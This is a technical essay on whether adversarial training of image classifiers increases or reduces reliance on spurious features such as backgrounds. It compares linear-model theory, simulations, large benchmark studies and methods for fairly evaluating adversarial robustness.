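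The scale of the copy also matters under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The next table shows the spurious feature's share of the prediction when the weights reproduce X₁ exactly with the smallest possible penalty.

| Attack norm | Copy at ⅓ of the core scale | Same scale | Copy at 3 times the core scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| ℓ2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| ℓ∞ | 0% | Any share | 100% |

Now suppose that in new data X₂ varies as much as before but is independent of X₁, as if ships and cars were equally likely to be on water. The average squared error of weights (1, 0) stays at 0.01. For (½, ½) it rises from 0.01 to 0.51. For (0, ⅓), with the larger copy, it rises to 2.01, which is worse than the 1.01 from always predicting zero.

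None of these weights exactly minimises the adversarial loss, because the penalty also shrinks all the weights. With two equal copies and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the minimiser is about (0.48, 0.48). At budgets above about 1.76, both weights are zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that every such regression has a budget above which setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss.

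### When the copy is imperfect

The exact copy makes the arithmetic simple, but it is a poor comparison with standard training. Both (1, 0) and (½, ½) minimise the standard loss, and gradient descent that starts from zero weights would arrive at (½, ½) without any attacks. If the correlation between the two features is 0.9 instead, only (1, 0) minimises the standard loss, and any weight on X₂ is due to the attacks. Minimising the formula above for a budget of 0.5 gives these results:

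| Training | Weights | Error on ordinary data | Error when X₂ is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ℓ1 attacks | (0.47, 0.47) | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| ℓ2 attacks | (0.69, 0.25) | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, equal scales | (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ℓ∞ attacks, X₂ three times larger | (0.60, 0.11) | 0.04 | 0.27 |

Adversarial training now fits ordinary data less well in order to reduce the penalty. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, the model gives the spurious feature some weight whenever the correlation is positive. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it does so only if the spurious feature's scale relative to the core feature, multiplied by the correlation, exceeds 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the scale of X₂ would have to be more than about 1.11 times that of X₁.

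### A game over the attacker's budget

Moayeri and colleagues explain the effect as a game between the attacker and the model. If the model uses only core features, the attacker needs to perturb only those. If the attacker's budget is large enough, the model then does better by also using the spurious features, which are less predictive but unperturbed. If the model used only spurious features, the attacker would have no reason to perturb the core ones. At equilibrium, the model uses both, with more weight on the spurious features as the budget grows.

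In the example with two equal copies, an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the prediction of (1, 0) by 0.5. The same attacker can move the prediction of (½, ½) by only 0.25, because a change to either feature moves the prediction by half as much. With the same budget, an ℓ2 attacker does best against (½, ½) by changing both features by 0.35, which moves the prediction by 0.35. An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by 0.5, which moves the prediction by 0.5.

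Security researchers had used the same idea without reference to spurious features. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) studied spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to change as few words or keywords as possible. Penalising the largest weight, the dual of an ℓ1 attack, evens out the weights and forces the attacker to change more features. Among the linear classifiers they compared, the one with this penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more words or keywords. This supports the idea that spreading the weights helps against such attackers, whatever the additional features represent.

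The game is less reassuring about how training proceeds. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analysed a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks, with features that are independent given the label. They prove that an equilibrium exists and that it gives no weight to any feature whose class averages are closer to zero than the attack budget. But alternating between the best attack and the best classifier may never reach it. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the attack reverses the weak features, so retraining on the attacked data makes their weights negative. The attacker then pushes the other way, and retraining makes the weights positive again. Moayeri and colleagues' theory likewise describes the minimum of the adversarial training objective, not the steps training takes.

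### Simulations with five features

To see how the minimiser behaves with more features, Moayeri and colleagues simulated a model with two core and three spurious features. The two core features each have a true weight of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. A parameter η controls how closely the spurious features follow the core ones. At η = 0.5, each spurious feature has a correlation of 0.55 with each core feature. They measured reliance by the norm fraction over spurious features (NFS):

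NFS(θ) = (sum of θᵢ² over spurious features) / (sum of θᵢ² over all features)

NFS is 0 if the model ignores the spurious features and 1 if it uses only those features. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9 and ℓ2 attacks, NFS is just over 0.1 at a budget of 0.5. At a budget of 1, the weights are (0.44, 0.31) and NFS is 0.33.

The five-feature simulations showed the same pattern. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, NFS rose with the budget. Under ℓ1 attacks it levelled off at 0.6, the proportion of features that were spurious (three out of five). This happens because the penalty falls on the largest weight, so a large budget pushes all the weights towards the same size, even those of features that predict poorly. NFS levelled off in the same way in simulations with four or ten core features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not use the spurious features when all features had the same scale.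 When Moayeri and colleagues enlarged the spurious features, NFS rose with both the scale of those features and the budget.

NFS has two drawbacks as a measure of reliance. It ignores the scale of the features, so weights (¼, ¼) have an NFS of 0.5 even if the spurious feature is three times as large and contributes three quarters of the prediction. It also ignores the total size of the weights, so it can be high for a model that barely responds to its input.

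In a final simulation, using η = 0.25, they compared an adversarially trained model that could use all five features with one restricted to the core features. They broke the correlations by adding random noise to the parameters that generate the spurious features. For ℓ∞ attacks, they also made the spurious features three times larger. This was necessary because, according to the formula, spurious features with these correlations get no weight until their scale is about 2.8. Neither model consistently had the lower loss on data like the training data, but the model with all five features consistently did worse under the shift.

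The direction of that last result was certain in advance, since a model that cannot use the spurious features is unaffected by any change to them. The added noise also makes the spurious features vary more, so some of the extra error comes from their larger size rather than from the broken correlation. The simulation is more useful for showing that adversarial training can put enough weight on these features for changes in them to cause meaningful error.

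### What the theorem proves

Moayeri and colleagues say they prove that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features. Their theorem establishes the form of the loss and its convexity. It follows that θ* is generally not the minimiser, and that the minimiser may give weight to spurious features. The claims that this weight rises with the budget, and that only large spurious features matter under ℓ∞ attacks, come from the simulations rather than the theorem.

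The claim about ℓ∞ attacks is not true in general. Suppose that Y is the sum of four independent core features, each with variance 1, and that a single spurious feature equals half that sum. Its variance is also 1, so all five features have the same scale. Predicting Y from the core features takes four weights of 1 and gives a penalty of 4ε. A weight of 2 on the spurious feature gives the same predictions with a penalty of 2ε. A model can therefore put weight on a background feature that summarises many separate details of an object, even if its scale is no larger than that of any of them.

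### Gaussian data, regression and limited training data

The assumption of normally distributed data matters least, because only the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on it. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that on any training set, the adversarial loss is the average of (|e| + ε‖θ‖_q)² over the examples. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the expected-value version of this formula, including for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. When one feature is an exact copy of the other, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) produce the same errors on every example whatever the distribution, so which has the lower adversarial loss still depends only on the norm.

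Using regression instead of classification is also a minor simplification. For a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and −1 and a loss ℓ that falls as the classifier becomes more confident of the right answer, Ribeiro and colleagues show that the worst loss on an example is

ℓ( y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_q )

The attacker reduces the margin by the same penalty, so spreading the weights over a copy helps a classifier in the same way.

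Limited training data matters more. Moayeri and colleagues assume unlimited examples and leave the finite case to future work. Ribeiro and colleagues studied linear regression with more features than examples, where many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. They prove that adversarial training with any attack budget up to a certain threshold selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. For ℓ2 attacks, standard gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same fit. Below the threshold, ℓ2 adversarial training adds no reliance on spurious features, because standard training has already spread the weights. Large image networks can often fit all their training images, so this case may be closer to practice than unlimited data, although such networks are not linear.

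### From linear models to networks

In a linear model, changing a feature by a given amount always has the same effect on the prediction. In a network, the effect depends on the image. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that for small budgets, the adversarial loss of a network is approximately

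standard loss + ε × (average norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input)

In a network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, so adversarial training also favors spreading sensitivity over many inputs, at least near the training images. The approximation does not show that the network will use the background, because it could instead spread its sensitivity over more of the object. Xin and colleagues expected adversarial training to help with changes of background, because its penalty resembles the one in a method for finding features that predict equally well in different environments.

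Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study the training of a two-layer nonlinear network that reads an image in patches. Each class has a strong feature that appears in a few patches, such as a cat's ears, and a weak one that appears in many, such as faint texture. They prove that standard training mainly teaches the network the weak features, whereas ℓ∞ adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the network's response to the strong ones. As in Tsipras and colleagues' linear model, adversarial training favors features that are strong relative to the perturbation budget. This agrees with the linear theory about the role of scale under ℓ∞ attacks, but it means that strong core features would benefit as well as strong spurious ones.

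The linear theory also predicts that ℓ∞ training leaves many features unused, because its penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a statistical method that sets many weights to zero. On data with ten variables from 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training and the lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights. *Inequality phenomenon in ℓ∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few features similarly dominate the predictions of networks after ℓ∞ adversarial training. Neither result shows whether the features the models rely on belong to the object.

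### Features that share pixels

In the model, the attacker changes core and spurious features directly, whereas an attacker on real images changes pixels. If the object and the background occupy different pixels, the theory still applies, but the size of each region matters. Suppose that 100 object pixels and 900 background pixels all carry the same signal. A linear predictor that gives each object pixel a weight of 1/100 has an ℓ2 norm of 0.1. Giving all 1,000 pixels a weight of 1/1000 reduces the norm to 0.03, and 90 per cent of the prediction then comes from the background. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty is 1 in both cases.

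Core and spurious features can also share pixels, as a hull and a photograph's overall tint do. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this case. Such overlap can reverse the roles of the norms. For example, an image might have two pixels, a core pattern that brightens both equally, and a spurious pattern that brightens the first and darkens the second. Both patterns have an ℓ2 length of 1 and always appear with equal strength. A predictor that uses only the core pattern has pixel weights (0.71, 0.71), and one that uses both patterns equally has (0.71, 0).

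| Attack norm | Penalised norm, core pattern only | Penalised norm, both patterns |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Here the spurious pattern gives no advantage under ℓ1 attacks and the largest advantage under ℓ∞ attacks, the opposite of the result for separate features. Only the ℓ2 result is unchanged, because Euclidean length does not depend on the choice of axes. The prediction that ℓ2 training increases reliance on spurious features is therefore more reliable than the prediction that ℓ∞ training does not increase it when the features' scale is small.

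### A standard model that ignores spurious features

The most restrictive assumption is that standard training has unlimited data and imperfectly correlated features, so in this model it finds θ* and gives spurious features no weight. Adversarial training can then only leave reliance on them at zero or increase it. Real networks do use backgrounds after standard training, so adversarial training could also reduce their reliance. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can explain why ℓ∞ training might ignore a spurious feature, but not why it sometimes lowers reliance compared with standard training. Wang and colleagues start from a model in which the standard classifier already uses the spurious feature, and find conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce this reliance.

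## The view that the effect depends on the data and the attack

On a third view, adversarial robustness and robustness to spurious features have no fixed relation. Training against attacks can increase a classifier's reliance on backgrounds, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The outcome depends on how well the background predicts the label, how easily the classifier can detect each feature, and which norm limits the attacker. Wang and colleagues derived such conditions in a small mathematical model. In tests of hundreds of image networks, robustness to attacks poorly predicted accuracy on new kinds of photograph, which supports the broader claim.

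### A model with two noisy features

Wang and colleagues give every image a label of +1 or −1, a core attribute that always equals the label, and a spurious attribute that equals the label with probability ζ. If the labels are "ship" and "car" and the spurious attribute is water or land, ζ = 0.95 means that 95 per cent of ships are on water and 95 per cent of cars on land. The classifier receives only a noisy feature for each attribute, normally distributed around μ if the attribute is +1 and around −μ if it is −1.

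A feature's separability, m, measures how well the feature predicts its attribute. For a feature that is a single number with noise of standard deviation σ, m = (μ/σ)². The feature's sign gives the right attribute 84 per cent of the time when m = 1 and 98 per cent when m = 4. The core feature has separability m₁ and the spurious feature has separability m₂.

Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attacks change with the network at every step. Wang and colleagues use a simpler stand-in that fits a classifier twice:

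1. Fit a linear classifier to the unaltered data.
2. Shift every training example by the budget ε, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to the shifted data.
4. Compare the two on unaltered test data in which the spurious attribute matches the label only half the time.

Each classifier maximises accuracy on its own training data. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the original classifier has weights μ₁ and τμ₂, where τ solves

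τ = tanh( ½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

When the spurious attribute is uninformative (ζ = ½), τ is 0, and it approaches 1 as ζ does. The accuracy on each group of images is

½ [ 1 + erf( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(2(m₁ + τ²m₂)) ) ]

with a plus sign if the spurious attribute matches the label and a minus sign if it does not. The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1. For m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 and ζ = 0.95, the classifier is right about 98 per cent of ships on water and 28 per cent of ships on land.

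### How each norm changes the balance

The classifier fitted to the shifted data has weights μ₁ − εδ₁ and cμ₂ − εδ₂, where c has the same role as τ did earlier, and δ₁ and δ₂ describe the direction of the shift. Both δ₁ and δ₂ are 1 for ℓ∞ attacks, while for ℓ2 attacks each is proportional to the original classifier's weight on the corresponding feature.

The table below gives the results of solving these equations for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and the matching ℓ2 budget of 0.14. Each cell shows the spurious weight divided by the core weight, followed by accuracy on the balanced test data.

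| Data | Standard | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate correlation (ζ = 0.7), m₁ = m₂ = 1 | 0.21 (83.1%) | 0.23 (82.9%) | 0.18 (83.4%) |
| Strong correlation (ζ = 0.95), core easier: m₁ = 4, m₂ = 1 | 0.35 (96.4%) | 0.36 (96.3%) | 0.33 (96.5%) |
| Strong correlation (ζ = 0.95), spurious easier: m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 | 0.89 (63.0%) | 1.27 (57.8%) | 1.26 (57.9%) |

The table follows the pattern that Wang and colleagues report. ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature if the correlation is moderate, or if it is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. Perturbations in both norms do harm if the correlation is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate.

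Small changes in the weights matter only for images near the decision boundary. Ships on water usually lie far from it because both features favour the right answer, but shifting all the data towards the boundary brings relatively many of them close to it. The classifier can then get more of them right by giving more weight to water. This is one of two competing effects, and it occurs under both norms.

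The other effect depends on the norm. An ℓ2 shift reduces each weight by the same proportion, which keeps their ratio the same, so reliance on water rises in every row. An ℓ∞ shift subtracts the same amount from each, which is a larger proportion of the smaller weight. In the top row, the weights start at 1 and 0.21, and subtracting 0.1 from each leaves 0.90 and 0.11. The pull towards water raises the smaller one again, but only to 0.16. In the bottom row, the weights start at 1 and 0.89, so subtracting 0.1 from each barely changes their ratio, and the pull towards water is the larger effect.

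The gains in the table are about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, while the losses in the bottom row exceed five points. The budget is also ten times the 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used for their theoretical plots. They checked the theory on synthetic data with two features, where a linear classifier attacked at every training step showed the same pattern as the stand-in. They did not test it on photographs, where separability is hard to measure or adjust.

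The stand-in also becomes unreliable at large budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 and the data in the top row, the refitted classifier gives the spurious feature a negative weight, about a tenth the size of the core weight, so water counts as evidence against ships. The same overshoot can keep alternating training from converging in Balcan and colleagues' game.

### Where the two theories conflict

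Moayeri and colleagues' 2022 theory and Wang and colleagues' model both predict that ℓ2 attacks increase reliance on spurious features, and that ℓ∞ attacks can do so when those features are strong enough. For weak spurious features under ℓ∞ attacks, the weight stays at zero in Moayeri and colleagues' theory but falls in Wang and colleagues' model.

The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about standard training. Moayeri and colleagues assume that a standard model already ignores spurious features, so an attack has no reliance on them to remove. In Wang and colleagues' model, the core feature is noisy, and the spurious feature supplies extra evidence whenever ζ is above ½. For example, a distant ship whose hull covers only a few pixels is easier to recognise with water around it. Wang and colleagues' assumptions are closer to how real networks behave.

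The theories also vary different properties of a feature. Moayeri and colleagues change its scale, while Wang and colleagues change its separability. But Wang and colleagues keep the noise at 1 in their plots, so a more separable feature is also a larger one. Tripling both the spurious feature and its noise leaves its separability unchanged but makes an ℓ∞ attack on it only a third as effective. With the data in the top row of the table, this reverses the result. The ratio of the weights, measured relative to the noise, rises slightly from 0.215 to 0.220 instead of falling to 0.18. Whether ℓ∞ training helps therefore depends on scale as well as separability, so the 2022 theory's emphasis on scale still holds.

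### Strength and spread in training

Both theories describe the classifier that training should arrive at. Other work follows what gradient descent learns along the way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a linear model with standard training, a core feature of strength β_c and a spurious feature of strength β_s. The model favours the spurious feature if

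β_s (2ζ − 1) > β_c

The spurious feature has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the core one at ζ = 0.95, and 2.5 times as strong at ζ = 0.7. This rule has the same form as the 2022 condition for ℓ∞ attacks, in which relative scale times correlation must exceed 1. Standard training may therefore already favour a spurious feature that is strong enough to gain weight under ℓ∞ training. For a nonlinear network, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the spurious feature dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

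In Li and Li's theory, which has a few strong features and many weak ones, the effect also depends on how much of the image a feature covers. In one simulation, one of each image's 16 patches had a robust feature of strength 2, and the other 15 had a non-robust feature of strength 1. Early in training, how quickly the network learns a feature depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across the patches, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. The network therefore learned the non-robust feature first, even under adversarial training, and its robust accuracy stayed at zero.

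The attack had a budget of 1.2, so it could erase a feature of strength 1 completely but left 0.8 of a feature of strength 2. Around the 150th pass through the data, the network relied so heavily on the non-robust feature that the attacks removed any benefit from learning more of it, and the robust feature became dominant.

Open sea around a ship does not fit this pattern because it is both strong and widespread. If it had strength 2 in 15 patches, its sum would be 120, compared with 8 for a hull in one patch, and the attack could not erase it. Under the same growth rule, a network would learn the sea first with or without adversarial training. Li and Li's result therefore favors core features only where the spurious ones are faint.

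Gradient descent can also produce vulnerable networks when no feature is spurious. In *Feature Averaging* (2024), the data has two classes, each made up of several clusters of examples, with k clusters in all. A two-layer network learns to use one neuron for all the clusters of a class, in effect averaging their features. In d dimensions, perturbations smaller than about √(d/k) can then fool it, although another network of the same kind would resist perturbations up to about √d.

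### Hundreds of networks on new photographs

If robustness to attacks carried over to natural changes, networks that resist attacks should do unusually well on new collections of photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this under 213 conditions with 204 networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Comparing raw accuracy would have been misleading, because networks that do better on the usual test images generally do better on new ones too. In their example, one model falls from 80 to 75 per cent on the new images and another from 90 to 76. The latter is more accurate on both sets, but it loses far more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the usual ones, using 78 networks with no special robustness training. A network's effective robustness is how far it exceeds that prediction:

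effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the network's accuracies on the usual and the new images. They also measured relative robustness, the network's acc₂ with the robustness method minus its acc₂ without it. A method can score well on effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, so a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

For ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions. Its correlation with robustness to PGD attacks was −0.05. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. There were two exceptions:

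- **Neighbouring video frames.** Adversarially trained networks exceeded the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But for ResNet-50 networks, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so they were still less accurate than their ordinary counterparts.
- **ImageNet-R.** This collection shows objects in paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One adversarially trained network exceeded the prediction by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7.

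The near-zero correlation with PGD robustness is strong evidence against a general link, but weaker evidence about backgrounds. ImageNetV2 was built to resemble the original ImageNet, so most of its ships are presumably still on water. A network could rely more on water without losing accuracy on ImageNetV2. A correlation across many networks can also hide effects that run in opposite directions.

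Changing a network directly can also affect the two properties differently. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adjusted the complexity of the functions that networks compute. Greater complexity tended to improve robustness to most of the attacks tested, but accuracy on shifted data did not follow this pattern.

### What large pretrained models changed

Of the methods Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Later models have gained much more from pretraining, in which a network learns from a large, general dataset before developers adapt it to a task.

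Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 networks on ten test sets, seven of them with shifted images. Their averages for two designs show how much the effect of adversarial training can vary:

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Pretraining on 14 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-L | 51.0 | 44.4 | 57.4 |
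| ViT-B | 35.8 | 39.1 | 51.9 |

Adversarial training lowered the average for ConvNext-L and raised it for ViT-B. The gain for ViT-B is partly due to a weak baseline, since ViT-B does poorly when trained on ImageNet alone. Liu and colleagues found a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness within the same architecture for most of the shifted test sets.

CLIP, the best-known early model to learn from images and their captions, classifies sketches and cartoons well without special training on them, as *AspectCLIP* (2026) notes. Adapting it to a specific task can reduce this robustness. According to *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025), mixing the adapted weights with the original ones gives a better balance between task performance and robustness.

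Robustness depends on more than the amount of training data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered images with coloured geometric masks, corruptions and changes of style, and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. Ten times more training data was associated with a failure rate about 3 points lower, and a model ten times larger with a rate about 13 points lower. The best model, DINOv2-G, failed 10.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than models trained on roughly 155 times as many images. The main difference may be that its developers selected its training images more carefully. Model design also matters. On one test set, ImageNet-O, a model in *CLIMP* (2026) beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data.

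Despite the title of their paper, Zimmerli and colleagues tested visible changes, not small perturbations computed from a network's gradients. A model that does well on their tests may still be easy to attack. Pretraining has produced large gains in natural robustness without adversarial training, as one would expect if natural and adversarial robustness are largely separate.

### A wider notion of robustness

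Critics in the 2019 debate about Ilyas and colleagues' paper saw its account of adversarial examples as one case of a familiar principle, that models fail on shifted data because they depend on superficial patterns in their training data. One network, for example, reached 50 per cent accuracy on ImageNet using only the finest detail in each picture, detail that looks plain grey to a person. On this view, an attack finds the most harmful shift within a set size limit.

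The critics added that adversarial training can replace one set of superficial patterns with another. It makes networks more robust to changes in fine and medium detail but less robust to broad, smooth changes. In one test, it reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. The critics therefore wanted researchers to test many kinds of change instead of focusing on small perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that these perturbations are a very small part of what a classifier should withstand.

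According to this argument, the two failures share a cause in a broad sense, since both come from patterns that people would not use, but a remedy for one will not necessarily fix the other.

Some kinds of robustness are nevertheless closely linked. Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under attack and errors in random noise have the same source. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value makes a classifier err on 1 per cent of noisy copies of an image. If the decision boundary is flat, it lies 2.33σ from the original image. In an image with 150,528 values, the noise has a typical length of 388σ, so an attacker who moves straight towards the boundary can reach it with a change about 170 times smaller than the noise. Reducing the error rate in noise to 0.1 per cent would move the boundary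 out to 3.09σ, so improving robustness to noise also makes attacks harder.

No such calculation connects small perturbations to a change of background from sea to land. Training on altered images can reduce reliance on backgrounds, but only if the alterations change the right features. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) repeated Ilyas and colleagues' experiment of training on altered images labelled with the target class, but used realistic alterations instead of imperceptible ones. On Waterbirds, the realistic alterations reduced reliance on spurious features far more than adversarial perturbations did, and worst-group accuracy was 12 per cent higher than with standard training.

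## What counts as a fair adversarial test for a model not trained against attacks

A method that makes a classifier rely less on backgrounds might also make it harder to attack. Checking this requires measuring adversarial robustness in networks that were not trained on attacked images, but the usual test is too severe to show much about them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy on attacked images, where the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or eight grey levels (an ℓ∞ limit). The best model scores 73.71 per cent. A network with standard training labels 94.78 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0 per cent of attacked ones.

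### The complaint and the reply

A test cannot rank networks with standard training if almost all of them score close to zero. Adversarially trained networks also have an advantage, because their developers usually train with the same norm and budget as the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) warns against testing a network only with the attack used in its training, because the network may have learned to resist only that attack.

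An adversarial test can be fair to a model that was not trained against attacks, because it measures a property that a user may need however the model was trained. Someone who runs a filter for banned images and expects people to try to evade it needs the filter to withstand attacks, even if its developers never prepared for them. Carlini and colleagues add that a network that is not robust to attacks within a norm budget is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks, although robustness within the budget does not guarantee robustness to realistic attacks.

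This reply justifies comparing standard with adversarial training at 8/255. It does not help in comparing two networks with standard training, because both score zero and we cannot tell which is harder to attack.

### A floor effect

Consider two invented networks, A and B, both with standard training. All the figures in this table are made up.

| Invented network | Clean accuracy | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
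|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| B | 94% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Networks A and B look identical at 8/255, but at 0.5/255 A classifies three times as many attacked images correctly as B. Statisticians call this a floor effect, which occurs when a test is so hard that scores are too low to show real differences. If a change in training had turned B into A, an experimenter who tested only at 8/255 would wrongly conclude that the change had no effect on robustness.

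Real networks behave similarly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested several training methods at four ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives some of the results. "Friendly" adversarial training uses perturbations only just strong enough to cause an error.

| Images and network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
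|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 74.39% | 68.33% | 62.14% | 49.59% | 28.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Friendly adversarial | 79.54% | 72.79% | 65.25% | 49.88% | 22.97% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Standard | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Adversarial (PGD) | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |

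An attack budget that separates networks on one dataset may be useless on another. A budget of one grey level is informative for the standard network on CIFAR-10, but on the bird photographs it already pushes accuracy as low as it can go. The bird photographs have 49 times as many pixels, all of which an ℓ∞ attacker may change, and the network has to tell 200 species apart.

### Many budgets, or one typical distance

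The simplest remedy is to test at many budgets and plot accuracy against budget, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. The curves for two networks may cross. In the table, the network trained with friendly adversarial training is over four points more accurate than the one trained with the usual adversarial training at 1/255, but over five points less accurate at 8/255, so neither is more robust in general.

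Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, give two rules for choosing the range of attack budgets. Adversarial training at the smallest budget should leave accuracy about as high as standard training does. The largest budget should either greatly reduce accuracy even after adversarial training or alter the images enough to confuse people. For ℓ∞ attacks, they used budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 grey levels. Networks with standard training need a range that starts lower, as the bird photographs show.

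*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) shows how much lower the attack budget can be for a model not trained against attacks. To compare attacks, Brendel and colleagues chose a separate ℓ∞ budget for each network so that the best attack would leave accuracy near 50 per cent. The budget was 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and 0.0006, or about a seventh of one grey level, for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

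Perturbations that small help describe what a network has learned, but not every attacker can use them. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so saving the picture would round the perturbation away. An attacker who has to upload a file needs a larger perturbation.

Instead of fixing a budget, a tester can measure how far each image is from an error. For an image x with true label y, the smallest successful perturbation has size

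d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

The median of d over the test images is a single number that stays above zero as long as the network classifies more than half of the unaltered images correctly. If images the network already gets wrong count as zero, the median is the budget at which the accuracy curve passes 50 per cent. Linear interpolation between the points in the invented table gives a median of about 0.7 grey levels for A and 0.3 for B.

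No practical attack is sure to find the smallest perturbation that fools a model, so the median size it finds is an upper bound on the true median. The measured median can vary greatly between attacks, so it means little unless the attack is named. For an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits, one well-known attack gave a median ℓ2 distance of 3.24. Brendel and colleagues got 1.15 with a new attack that starts from a very different, misclassified image and follows the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications towards the original.

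### Unfamiliar attacks and equal clean accuracy

Testing with a kind of perturbation that no developer trained against reduces the advantage some models gain from training against the test attack. Kang and colleagues trained networks against five kinds: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, changes to the numbers that JPEG compression stores, and elastic distortions that shift pixels slightly. They then tested every network on every kind, at six or seven budgets each, for 32 attacks in all. Training against large elastic distortions lowered accuracy on all the other kinds. ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than ℓ∞ training on ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy on all the others, so a test with ℓ∞ attacks alone would have favoured ℓ∞ training.

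*Auto-ART* (2026) reported a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points across ten models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking. Much of a high score can therefore depend on which norm the test uses.

Switching to a new norm does not make the test neutral, however. Every ℓ∞ perturbation also has some ℓ2 length, so training against one gives partial protection against the other. The standard network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments also reached the accuracy floor under ℓ2 attacks, so testers still need small perturbation budgets when they change the norm.

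Differences in clean accuracy complicate all these comparisons, since an image that a network already gets wrong cannot count as robust. One adjustment is to divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, as Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) did for 326 ImageNet models in *Beyond Accuracy*. This gives the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack, but it can favour poor classifiers. A model that falls from 50 to 40 per cent accuracy keeps 80 per cent of its correct answers, while one that falls from 90 to 60 keeps only 67 per cent, even though the second model is more accurate both with and without the attack.

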